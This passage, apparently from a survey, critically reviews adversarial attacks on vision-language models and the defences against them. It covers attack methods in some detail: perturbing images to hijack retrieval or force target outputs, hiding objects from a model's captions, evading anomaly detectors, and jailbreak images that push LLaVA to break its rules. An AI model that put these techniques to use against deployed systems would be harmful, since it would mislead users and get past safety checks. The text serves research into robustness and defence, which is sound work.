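| MPCAttack | 63.33 | 92.10 | 29.54 | 63.99 |

The untargeted rates probably include some failures that the attacks didn't cause. Chain of Attack almost never produces the target meaning, yet it counts as an untargeted success for a quarter of the Flickr30K images. The model's descriptions there are compared with human captions, and a model can describe even an unaltered photograph quite differently from the people who captioned it. This affects the targeted rates less, because a description rarely resembles an unrelated target by accident.

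### Why matching a text takes an image out of its region

The obvious targeted attack is to pick a text, such as "a photo of an elephant", and change an image's pixels to maximise the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings. But because of the modality gap, even a real photograph of an elephant has an embedding far from that of the text. An image that matches the text very closely must therefore have an embedding outside the region where image embeddings normally lie.

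Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, calculated how well an altered image can match the target texts if it has to stay near real images. Take all images and all texts about the target concept. Let Δ be the difference between their mean embeddings, and let σ_I and σ_T be the average squared distances of the images and the texts from their own means. The altered image may have an average squared distance of at most β from the real images. Its lowest possible average squared distance from the texts is then

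$$\Big(\max\big\{\|\Delta\|-\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_I},\;0\big\}\Big)^2+\sigma_T$$

The proof uses the fact that the average squared distance from a point to a cloud equals the squared distance to the cloud's mean plus the cloud's spread. The limit β therefore confines the altered image to a ball of radius √(β − σ_I) around the mean image. The best point in that ball lies on the straight line to the mean text. With invented values of 0.8 for the length of Δ, 0.2 for σ_I and 0.3 for σ_T, the formula gives:

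| Limit β | Movement towards the texts | Average squared distance from the texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

The theorem assumes that the attacker can place the embedding anywhere, but a real attack can reach only the embeddings that its pixel budget allows. The average distance also ignores direction. In this example, the average squared distance between two ordinary images is 0.4, so the altered image in the middle row is no further from the real images than they are from one another. But ordinary images differ mostly at right angles to the gap, and the altered image has moved along it, so a detector that accounts for direction could still flag it.

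The modality gap is less of an obstacle for an attacker who only wants an image to rank first in a search. An altered image whose embedding crosses only part of the gap can outrank every real photograph, as can the CLIPMasterPrints images of Freiberger and colleagues.

### CrossFire turns the target into a picture or a sound

An attacker can also avoid crossing the gap by converting the target text into the same type of input as the file to be altered. CrossFire, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024), uses Stable Diffusion to generate an image from text such as "A huge tiger", or Stable Audio to generate a sound from text such as "A tiger is barking". It then uses PGD to change the original image or recording so that its embedding is as close as possible to that of the generated one.

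They tested CrossFire on ImageBind, a model that places images, text, sound and other inputs in a common space. They took 100 files from each of six data sets, altered them, and passed the altered files' embeddings to two generators. BindDiffusion generated an image, which counted as a success if a classifier chose "a tiger" from ten animal labels. PandaGPT generated a text, which counted as a success if it contained the word "tiger". They compared CrossFire with an earlier attack that matches the file directly to the target text. The figures are success rates in percent, with changes limited to 8/255 for images and 0.05 for recordings.

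| Data set | Text matching, drawn image | CrossFire, drawn image | Text matching, written text | CrossFire, written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 49 | 93 | 42 | 79 |
| MSCOCO | 56 | 97 | 47 | 87 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 48 | 90 | 44 | 74 |
| WikiArt (paintings) | 53 | 91 | 45 | 78 |
| AudioCaps (recordings) | 76 | 94 | 51 | 86 |
| AudioSet (recordings) | 72 | 90 | 51 | 82 |

Dou and colleagues' measurements suggest that text matching crosses the modality gap while CrossFire stays on the image side, although they credit CrossFire's better results to bridging the gap. A real photograph of a tiger has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the generated tiger picture but only 0.29 with the text. Text matching raises an altered ImageNet image's similarity to the text from 0.03 to 0.86, about three times the real photograph's. The generators probably work better with embeddings from the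 region where images normally lie, so a close match with the text helps them less.

The test is also narrow, since all the main results use a tiger as the target and the classifier can choose only among ten animals. With the target "A dog is playing ball", CrossFire's success rate at 8/255 on ImageNet fell to 49% for drawn images and 9% for written text. The cosine similarity with the generated picture was still 0.93, so the optimisation had worked, and the second element was lost either in the embedding or in the generators.

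When the generators used the encoder OpenCLIP instead of ImageBind, CrossFire still succeeded for 86% of drawn images, which is surprisingly high for transfer between independent models. In a classification test by Zhang and colleagues, also at 8/255, text matching transferred from ImageBind to a transformer version of OpenCLIP in only 28.65% of cases. The tasks differ, but the two encoders in the CrossFire test may also have had much in common, which would help explain its higher rate.

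### In a search, matching the text works better

One version of AttackVLM (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) matches the altered image to the target text, and another, like CrossFire, matches it to a picture generated from that text. Zhang and colleagues compared the picture-matching version and CrossFire with direct text matching, which they call Illusion Attack, and with their own Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA). They ran the attacks on three models with a common space (ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE), with full access to each.

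In classification, the image is the query and has to rank the target class first. In retrieval, the image is a candidate and has to rank first for a caption about the target. The attacker knows the class or a keyword, but not the exact prompt or caption. "After detection" is the share of all attempts that both get past an anomaly detector and succeed. These are averages in percent over the three models and two data sets per task, at 8/255:

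| Attack | Classification | After detection | Retrieval at R@1 | After detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, picture matching | 37.26 | 28.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CrossFire | 35.12 | 30.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Illusion Attack, text matching | 93.18 | 20.04 | 46.49 | 14.84 |
| PTA | 98.31 | 84.17 | 77.72 | 61.80 |

The geometry may explain the zeros. An image that imitates a generated picture of a boat is at best one more boat picture on the same side of the gap as the real ones, and it has to match a caption the attacker hasn't seen better than all of them do. Matching the image to text instead gives it an advantage that no natural image has. In classification, an imitation only has to resemble an elephant more than it resembles the other classes, and about a third of imitations do.

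This also reconciles the table with CrossFire's results. Which route is better depends on the use. An image generator has to interpret the embedding, so it matters whether the embedding looks like that of an image, while a search only compares scores.

### Several wordings instead of one

Optimising an image to match a target text can also fail when the query is worded differently. An image optimised for "A photo of an elephant" ranked first for that exact query but much lower for "A walking elephant".

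PTA replaces the single text with many that mention the target, called proxies, and adds real images of the target to keep the altered image inconspicuous. With v for the altered image's embedding, t_j for the n proxy texts and x_i for the m real images, it minimises

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v\cdot t_j\;+\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|v-x_i\|$$

The first sum depends only on the average embedding of the proxy texts, just as SGA's loss depends on the sum of its caption embeddings. There may be no single sentence with an embedding near that average. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a well-chosen sentence would do almost as well. In retrieval on MSCOCO, text matching had a success rate of 14.06% with a random target sentence and only 18.11% with the most central of 5,000 candidates, while PTA reached 48.96%.

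An image that answers many phrasings can also damage searches for other images. Zhang and colleagues put altered images into the MSCOCO collection and measured how often a caption still retrieved its own image first. The figures are R@1 in percent:

| Altered images in the collection | ImageBind | LanguageBind | One-PEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.02 | 39.62 | 37.47 |
| SGA, 10% | 36.86 | 35.54 | 33.91 |
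| Illusion Attack, 1% | 37.42 | 34.55 | 36.55 |
| PTA, 1% | 20.04 | 12.26 | 32.83 |

SGA does about as much damage here as an untargeted attack can. If an altered image spoils only the searches for itself, altering a tenth of the images can lower ImageBind's score of 41.02% by about a tenth, or 4.1 points, and SGA lowers it by 4.16. PTA lowers it by 21 points with a tenth as many altered images, because each one also comes up in searches for other images.

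One-PEACE loses much less. Its embeddings are more spread out within each modality, so a few dozen proxy texts represent the possible queries less well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied class prompts could make classification more robust for the same reason. When they optimised images for one standard prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 99.58% on that prompt to 80.51% on a varied set of 80 prompts.

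### What makes a targeted image stand out

An image that matches a text too well stands out from other images. Zhang and colleagues ranked altered images by how unusual their LanguageBind embeddings were compared with those of 100 ordinary images. On four detectors, the images from Illusion Attack had an average rank of about 1%, so they were nearly always the most unusual. A detector therefore cuts the success rate of text matching in classification from 93.18% to 20.04%. The success rate of picture matching falls far less, as one would expect, since its embeddings stay among those of images.

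PTA's second term reduces the problem more in classification than in retrieval. In classification, its images ranked between 22% and 71%, depending on the detector, so they looked fairly ordinary. In retrieval, they ranked between 3% and 9%, so a system that discarded the most unusual tenth of its images would still catch an altered image of average rank, but it would also discard many genuine images.

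Increasing α hides the altered image better by keeping it closer to real images, but it also makes the image match fewer of the unseen texts, which is the trade-off in the theorem. When the detector is on, PTA's success rate falls from 98.31% to 84.17% in classification and from 77.72% to 61.80% in retrieval. Each drop combines the images that the detector caught with the matches lost by hiding, because α was zero in the tests without a detector.

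### Varying how a text-generating model reads the image

Against a text-generating model, the attacker can instead choose a target answer, such as the word "unknown", and compute the gradient of that answer's probability through the whole surrogate model. The image then doesn't have to match any text embedding, so the gap between image and text embeddings doesn't limit the attack directly. These attacks are hard to transfer, however, because the adapter between the image encoder and the language model differs from model to model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on the visual parts alone ignore these differences.

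The DynVLA attack varies the surrogate's adapter while it computes the perturbation, whereas MABA trains a stand-in for an adapter. At every step, DynVLA picks a random place in the image, adds a smooth bump of extra attention there and rescales the attention weights to sum to 1. For example, if the weights on four regions are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, adding 0.6 to the third changes them to about 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06. The perturbation then has to produce the chosen answer even when the model attends to another part of the image. Unlike the augmentations in SGA and SADCA, DynVLA doesn't randomly transform the pixels.

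An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the target exactly, except that for MiniGPT-4 only the first sentence had to match. The success rates below are in percent, for the target "unknown" and a budget of 16/255. The baseline is plain PGD through the whole model.

| Surrogate to target | Baseline | DynVLA |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) to BLIP-2 (OPT 2.7B) | 9.7 | 62.0 |
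| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) to MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 3.7 | 57.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) to BLIP-2 (FlanT5-xxl) | 14.1 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna 7B) to LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna 13B) | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna 7B) to LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The names in brackets are the language models. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all use the same image encoder and the same type of adapter, called a Q-Former, which draws information from the image by cross-attention. The large gains therefore show transfer between different language models with nearly the same image encoder and adapter. LLaVA has a simple projection instead of a Q-Former, so DynVLA varies the attention inside its language model. The gain from 4.3% to 5.7% is about 14 of 1,000 images. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack generalises poorly to models with a very different architecture.

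Success also depends on the prompt and the target text. The same transfer from InstructBLIP to BLIP-2 succeeded in 62.0% of cases with classification prompts, 24.6% with captioning prompts and 18.6% with specific questions about the image. The target "cat" succeeded in over 80% of cases on every model tested, far more often than "unknown" or "I am sorry". Cats are common in photographs, so it is easier to make a language model mention one. A high success rate on one easy target therefore doesn't show that an attacker can control what a model writes.

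### Combining three kinds of encoder

MPCAttack is on the other side of this disagreement, since it optimises image features and never computes a gradient through a language model's answer. It relies instead on three encoders trained in different ways: CLIP on images paired with texts, DINOv2 on images alone, and the image encoder of a small InternVL3 model together with a language model. Each encoder turns the altered, source and target images into vectors. The attack scales each vector to length one, joins the three vectors for each image end to end, and pulls the altered image's joined vector towards the target's and away from the source's.

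Li and colleagues claim that joining the vectors balances the encoders adaptively. The algebra doesn't support this. With c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the cosines in the separate encoders, the cosine between two joined vectors is

$$\frac{c_1+c_2+c_3}{3}$$

The loss gives every encoder's cosine the same weight at every step. Unlike with three separate losses, a strong match in one encoder can make up for a weak match in another. With the published weights, the printed loss stops pulling the image towards the target by the time the image is equally similar to the source and the target, so the experiments presumably used a different form.

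The ablation gives more direct evidence that mixing encoders helps. Removing any encoder lowered the success rate, and removing CLIP lowered it most, probably because many text-generating models have image encoders trained in a similar way. Overlap between the surrogates and the target models doesn't explain the whole gain, since MPCAttack's targeted success rate exceeded FOA-Attack's by 16.4 points on InternVL3-8B, a larger relative of one surrogate, and by 19.9 points on GLM-4.1V, which is from another family.

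MPCAttack combines picture and text in a single target. A language model describes the target image, CLIP embeds the description, and the attack aims for a weighted average of the image and text embeddings, which lies partway across the modality gap. This mixture transferred better than the image embedding alone, but too much weight on the text made the attack worse. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to semantic information that the image embedding doesn't fully capture. That is plausible, since a one-sentence description leaves out most incidental detail of the target picture, but they didn't test how the target's position relative to the gap affects the result.

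### Hiding an object without inventing another

Sometimes the chosen wrong meaning is the same scene with one object missing. Suppressing the object's features is the counterpart of pushing an image away from its caption, and it has the same drawback, because it doesn't determine what the model will see instead. In one example from Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, suppressing a person on a park bench led InstructBLIP to mention a fire hydrant that wasn't there. (The "gap" in their title is a hole in the representation of one image, not the modality gap.)

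Their attack, Background-Consistent Re-encoding (BCR), makes the model process the object's part of the image as background. It works on the vectors that the image encoder computes for individual patches in several of its later layers. One loss makes the patches that contain the object match the background patches in mean and standard deviation. Another makes each object patch resemble a weighted average of background patches, and a third keeps the background patches as they were. In the park example, the model no longer mentioned the person but still described the pigeons and the bench.

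The table compares BCR with VIP, an attack that suppresses attention to the object, and with simply masking the object, all on InstructBLIP. Concealment is the share of images in which the object disappears from the description, and preservation is the share of originally mentioned objects that remain. Hallucination is the share of mentioned objects that are new and that a separate detector can't find in the image.

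| Data set and method | Concealment | Preservation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, masking | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, VIP | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, BCR | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| MSCOCO, masking | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| MSCOCO, VIP | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| MSCOCO, BCR | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

BCR conceals about as many objects as VIP on ImageNet and more on MSCOCO, and it leaves much more of the description intact. The hallucination figures are harder to trust because in every row they equal 1 minus preservation, although the two measures are defined differently and need not add up to 1. The same is true of the other two models tested, with one exception, so the hallucination column may not be an independent measurement. In the ablation, the complete attack on InstructBLIP has a hallucination rate of 0.08, and the two figures don't add up to 1. Guesmi and Shafique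 found that this rate rose when they removed either of the losses that blend the object into the background.

With BCR, the model can still invent objects, despite the "hallucination-free" in the paper's subtitle. In an underwater scene, the model reported a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. The sea urchin is false but fits a coral reef, so a reader who couldn't see the image would have less reason to doubt it than the fireworks the model described under VIP.

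The attack requires full access to the model and a box around the object. Its stated budget is 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that equals 51/255, more than three times the budget in the DynVLA and MPCAttack experiments. No one has tested whether an attacker could blend an object into its background this well at 8/255, or on a model they can't inspect.

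## Defences

Researchers have tried to defend vision-language models by changing the attention between image and text, the embedding features, the training process, or the image just before the model processes it. They have mostly tested these defences against attackers who change only pixels and have full access to the model. TMM and related attacks also change the text, and they compute the perturbation on a different model from the one they attack.

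New defences are usually compared with adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and adjust its weights until it resists. For CLIP, two versions are TeCoA, which trains the model to match altered images to the text for their correct class, and FARE, which trains it to keep an altered image's embedding close to the one the original CLIP gives the unaltered image. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 16 image classification data sets. It measured clean accuracy, the percentage of correct answers on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, the percentage under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255.

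| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 61.51 | 0.06 |
| TeCoA | 35.57 | 10.15 |
| FARE | 46.23 | 3.78 |

TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by 26 points and raises robust accuracy by 10 points. Most newer defences aim to improve robustness while losing less clean accuracy.

### Keeping attention where it was

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models*, observed that adversarial examples shift attention between image and text and distort attention within each modality. Their training method, AGH-MAT, addresses the shift by making the attention on an altered example match the attention on the clean one, both from text to image and from image to text. It also uses the original model to constrain the one in training, to preserve its general abilities. To correct the distortion,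 AGH-MAT combines geometric features from early layers with more abstract features from later ones.

This defence is aimed most closely at attacks like TMM, because it covers attacks on text and on both modalities together, and TMM uses attention to choose its targets. The abstract reports superior performance on 15 data sets but gives no accuracies and doesn't name the attacks. Stable attention might not be enough to stop TMM, which can damage the features of a dog, for example, while the target model still attends to the dog.

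### Subtracting attention to function words

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, attribute part of the models' vulnerability to function words such as "is" and "the". Their targeted PGD attack on the Flickr30K test images raised the share of images that were more similar to function words than to content words from 0% to 80.3%. Deleting the function words reduced the attack success rate by only about 0.5% in relative terms, and it lowered ALBEF's R@1 for retrieving captions from 95.90% to 94.30%.

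Their method, Function-word De-Attention (FDA), keeps the words and changes the cross-attention of a fusion model. Alongside the usual attention output A, it computes what the output would be if the text contained only function words. It does this twice, normalising the scores once across image regions and once across words, which gives two estimates of the distraction, D₁ and D₂. A gate G adjusts their strength, and the model continues with

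$$\hat{A}=\min\big(A-G(D_1),\;A-G(D_2)\big)$$

If one value in A is 0.8 and the two gated estimates are 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.5. FDA uses a list of 93 function words and works best when applied to half of the attention heads in the first one or two layers of the multimodal encoder. The model is trained with FDA during ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial examples.

Tian and colleagues tested FDA with three targeted attacks on images. APGD is a stronger variant of PGD. The masked version hides the function words while computing the perturbation, to evade FDA. These are the results on Flickr30K at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The paper labels the task as finding images, but the clean scores are those for finding captions.

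| Model | Clean R@1 | PGD success | APGD success | Masked APGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 95.90 | 8.72 | 16.09 | 80.92 |
| ALBEF with FDA | 95.60 | 7.90 | 13.70 | 75.80 |
| TCL | 94.90 | 37.66 | 81.11 | 81.63 |
| TCL with FDA | 94.40 | 30.36 | 58.64 | 86.24 |
| BLIP | 97.20 | 61.18 | 86.39 | 71.27 |
| BLIP with FDA | 96.50 | 15.86 | 28.37 | 60.64 |

An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, and FDA lowers the success rate of the best attack by 26 percentage points on BLIP and 5 on ALBEF but raises it by 5 on TCL. The abstract's average reductions of 53% for BLIP, 18% for ALBEF and 13% for TCL look better because they are relative and give weak attacks as much weight as strong ones. On visual grounding, FDA stopped more than 90% of the attacks that had succeeded, but only 4 to 12% of attacks succeeded without a defence.

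FDA adds little to FARE against untargeted attacks on ALBEF. At 4/255, untargeted PGD succeeded in 96.43% of cases with FARE alone and 96.42% with both.

Tian and colleagues reduced the success of PGD and APGD on ALBEF by 23.07% when they subtracted the attention to function words, and by 15.10% when they subtracted the attention to adjectives instead. About two thirds of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on choosing function words.

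TMM is unlikely to select function words, and if it replaces "dog", subtracting the attention to "the" won't restore the match. FDA also needs cross-attention between words and image regions, which CLIP lacks, so FDA can't protect CLIP without changes.

Tian and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot image and text embeddings in two dimensions. In ALBEF, the two modalities were scattered apart after TeCoA or FARE training, but close together with FDA. Adversarial training may therefore widen the modality gap, but the plots can't establish this because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances.

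### Sorting features by modality

In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) treat each dimension of CLIP's common space as a feature and calculate which modality dominates it. With x_{i,d} for the value of dimension d in the i-th image embedding and y_{i,d} for its value in the matching text embedding, the modality dominance score is

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|x_{i,d}|}{|x_{i,d}|+|y_{i,d}|}$$

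The average covers more than 10,000 pairs. A score near 1 means that the dimension is large mainly for images, and a score near 0 means that it is large mainly for texts. Yan and colleagues call a dimension image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean, text-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation below the mean, and cross-modal otherwise.

The table uses invented values for one image-text pair to show how these classes relate to the two kinds of features in TMM. The last column gives each dimension's contribution to the dot product between the image and text embeddings.

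| Image value | Text value | Score | Contribution to the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.090 |

The top two rows resemble modality-discrepancy features, since they belong mostly to one modality and hardly affect the match. The third row resembles a modality-consistency feature. The fourth row gets the same score as the third even though its image and text disagree, because the formula ignores the sign. The score measures whether both modalities use a dimension, not whether they share content, which is what TMM distinguishes.

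The two classifications also apply to different things, since a dimension keeps its class for every input, whereas TMM's classes depend on the caption. A dimension with a value of 0.60 for every image and 0.02 for every text would still count as image-dominant under the score, even though it contributes to the modality gap without distinguishing one image from another.

To check their classes of dimensions, Yan and colleagues deleted some dimensions and measured the accuracy of a simple classifier. Deleting the image-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting the same number of random dimensions lowered it to 75.7%. For text, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.3% without the text-dominant dimensions and to 69.3% without random ones. The classes therefore carry some specific information, but the differences are small.

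The sizes of the classes are also uncertain. The paper describes cross-modal features as the majority, but this experiment has 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and only 44 cross-modal dimensions. No set of scores could give these counts under the one-standard-deviation rule, so the experiment must have used a different cut-off.

The repair test starts with an adversarial image and a harmless partner. It changes the adversarial image until the two embeddings are close in a chosen set of dimensions I, by minimising

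$$\big\|F_{\text{adv}}[I]-F_{\text{ben}}[I]\big\|_2$$

F_adv is the embedding of the adversarial image, and F_ben is the embedding of the harmless one. Yan and colleagues made 50 adversarial images, tried each one 100 times on LLaVA-1.5, and used another language model to judge whether the attack had worked. The sets of dimensions were the same size.

| Dimensions repaired | Attack success rate |
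|---|---|
| None | 73.26 |
| Image-dominant | 62.71 |
| Random | 54.28 |
| Cross-modal | 35.44 |
| Text-dominant | 24.89 |

These images contained harmful phrases meant to make the model break its rules, which explains why the text-dominant dimensions mattered most. The ranking could differ for TMM, which should do much of its damage in shared content. The repair also needs a suitable harmless partner for each image, and a defender who already had the clean original could simply use that. Yan and colleagues don't report how the repair affects ordinary images.

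### Learning from two teachers

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher. *MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses two teachers, both larger versions of CLIP. One was adversarially trained and guides the student on altered images, while an ordinary one guides it on clean images. The method gives the adversarially trained teacher more weight when its confidence is high relative to the other's.

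The balance between the teachers strongly affects the result. When Li and colleagues gave both losses equal weight, clean accuracy rose from 61.96% to 72.14%, but robust accuracy fell from 34.56% to 11.54%. With the confidence-based weights, these were the results on ImageNet for a student with a transformer image encoder:

| PGD budget | One adversarial teacher | MMT-ARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.84 | 63.48 |
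| 1/255 | 49.00 | 49.34 |
| 2/255 | 34.56 | 34.78 |
| 3/255 | 22.72 | 22.24 |
| 4/255 | 13.76 | 12.92 |

MMT-ARD thus mainly improves clean accuracy. The abstract reports a gain of 4.32 points in robust accuracy, but that would require a starting value of 45.02%, which doesn't appear in these results. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose more for a convolutional student, ResNet-101, from 20.44% to 27.30%. The tests alter only images, even though the method's name includes the word "multimodal".

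### Protecting the more vulnerable modality

An attacker who can change several modalities will get the most from the one to which the model is most sensitive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, estimate this sensitivity from the gradient. They let an attacker change the features of modality m, written x_m, by up to λ times their length. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by at most

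$$\lambda\,\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|\,\|x_m\|$$

If text and video features both have length 10, but the gradient has length 0.2 for text and 0.5 for video, the same λ does 2.5 times as much damage through the video. The VARMAT training method adds the gradient lengths of all modalities to the loss, so the model learns to reduce the largest ones most.

VARMAT leaves the length of the features out of its penalty because a model could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its features. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that included it. With one form of adversarial training, this version reached 74.52% robust accuracy against PGD on the features, compared with 68.58% for VARMAT, but only 29.51% against attacks on the raw inputs, compared with 50.03% for VARMAT. A defence can therefore look strong only because it fits the constraints of one attack.

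The main tests used a model for video, text and audio. On CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment-recognition data set, VARMAT raised robust accuracy from 55.76% to 68.49% at λ = 0.5 and kept clean accuracy at about 79%. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack that concentrates the budget on the most vulnerable modality, and VARMAT raised accuracy under this attack from 55.12% to 64.91%. On another data set, AVMNIST, one version gained 11 points of accuracy against PGD but lost more than 5 points of clean accuracy.

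These results don't show how VARMAT would affect CLIP or ALBEF. The attacks add small vectors to a text's features, and these vectors need not correspond to any sentence. TMM instead replaces a real word, which can change the features abruptly.

### Keeping the reasons for a decision stable

Feng, Wu and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, leave CLIP's weights unchanged and train only a few vectors, called prompts, that they insert into both encoders. Their method, CBA-FAPT, compares how the model reaches its decision on a clean image and on an altered one. It multiplies the attention each image patch or word receives by the effect of its features on the final score, which gives one map for the patches and one for the words. Training penalises any difference between the clean and altered versions of each map.

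Feng and colleagues found that changing only the image also changed the map for the text, and they present this as a vulnerability. This happens largely because the score is the cosine between the image and text embeddings, so its gradient with respect to the text embedding depends on the image embedding. Any attack that changes the image embedding will therefore change the text map too.

They trained the prompts on 16 ImageNet images per class with perturbations of 1/255, then measured accuracy on ImageNet and ten other data sets under a PGD attack with 100 steps. The averages were as follows:

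| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 61.91 | 4.26 |
| FAP, an earlier prompt method | 47.76 | 24.23 |
| CBA-FAPT | 49.67 | 24.69 |

The gain over FAP is larger on classes left out of training, where robust accuracy rises from 21.86% to 25.44% and clean accuracy from 49.58% to 55.74%. The maps account for only part of this gain. Compared with training on adversarial examples alone, adding a loss on clean images raised robust accuracy on new classes by 3.13 points, and adding the two map losses raised it by another 2.06.

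### Perturbing the image again

A defender can also leave the model as it is and change each incoming image. Test-Time Counterattack (TTC) uses PGD to push the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, rather than toward the right answer, which the defender doesn't know. This assumes that if the image is adversarial, the push will undo the attack.

Jiang and colleagues argue that TTC searches too narrow a range of directions. Their version, DOC, adds a random direction r^⊥, at a right angle to the normalised gradient g, to every step:

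$$d=g+\lambda r^{\perp}$$

DOC carries over part of its earlier steps as momentum. It takes four steps of 3/255 within a budget of 4/255, so the counter-perturbation may be as large as the attack.

To avoid damaging clean images, DOC measures how much an image's embedding turns when small random noise is added, and uses this to set the strength of the counter-perturbation. The paper's text describes a large turn as a sign of an attack, but its formula gives the strongest counter-perturbation to images whose embeddings turn least. The formula would make sense if the embeddings of adversarial images turned less than those of clean images.

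These are averages over the same 16 data sets as in the comparison of TeCoA and FARE. CW is another attack based on optimisation.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 55.63 | 21.22 | 20.61 |
| DOC | 58.26 | 31.02 | 28.18 |

DOC appears to give three times TeCoA's robust accuracy while losing much less clean accuracy. In the ablation, the robustness comes from the random directions and momentum, and the better clean accuracy comes from the noise test. However, these figures are averages, and the losses on some datasets are large. On ImageNet, clean accuracy falls from 59.72% to 41.91%. On PCAM, which has only two classes, the robust accuracy of 52.95% is hardly better than guessing.

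The comparison with TeCoA is also uneven. PGD can use TeCoA's new weights to compute the perturbation, but DOC is applied only after the attack is complete. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them, but their main experiments include no such attack on DOC. An attacker who knew about DOC could look for a perturbation that still works after the counter-perturbation.

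The transfer attacks SGA and SADCA vary the image during optimisation, which may incidentally help their perturbations survive DOC better than those of plain PGD. However, transferred perturbations usually start out weaker on the target model.

Other measures at this stage do not change the pixels. Post-processing that closes the modality gap changes only the embeddings, and detectors for targeted adversarial images reject suspicious inputs.

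### The attacks missing from the tests

None of these papers reports a result against TMM, Co-Attack or SGA. For AGH-MAT, the abstract leaves open which multimodal attacks the experiments used.

| Defence | What the attacker changed | Multimodal transfer attack | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGH-MAT | Not specified in the abstract | Not specified | Not specified |
| FDA | Images | No | Yes, masked APGD |
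| Repair by feature class | Images | No | No |
| MMT-ARD | Images | No | No special attack, only PGD |
| VARMAT | Features of video, images, text and audio | No | Attack on the weakest modality, but none designed to evade VARMAT |
| CBA-FAPT | Images | No | No special attack, only PGD |
| DOC | Images | No | No |

MMT-ARD and CBA-FAPT consist of trained weights or prompts, which PGD with full access to the finished model already uses. The lack of a special attack is therefore a smaller problem for them than for DOC.

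Transfer attacks would be a useful check, because a defence can distort the gradients an attacker needs without correcting the model's errors. PGD then fails on the defended model, but a perturbation from another model can still succeed because it was computed without those gradients. FDA's results on BLIP suggest a similar problem, since APGD succeeds in 28.37% of cases, but in 60.64% when the attacker leaves out the function words.

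TMM's word substitutions can change a caption's meaning, so testing a defence against them requires more care. If the attack replaces "dog" with "cat", a model that still matches the caption to a photograph of a dog counts as robust, although the caption is now wrong. Training on such captions could teach a model to ignore changes in meaning.
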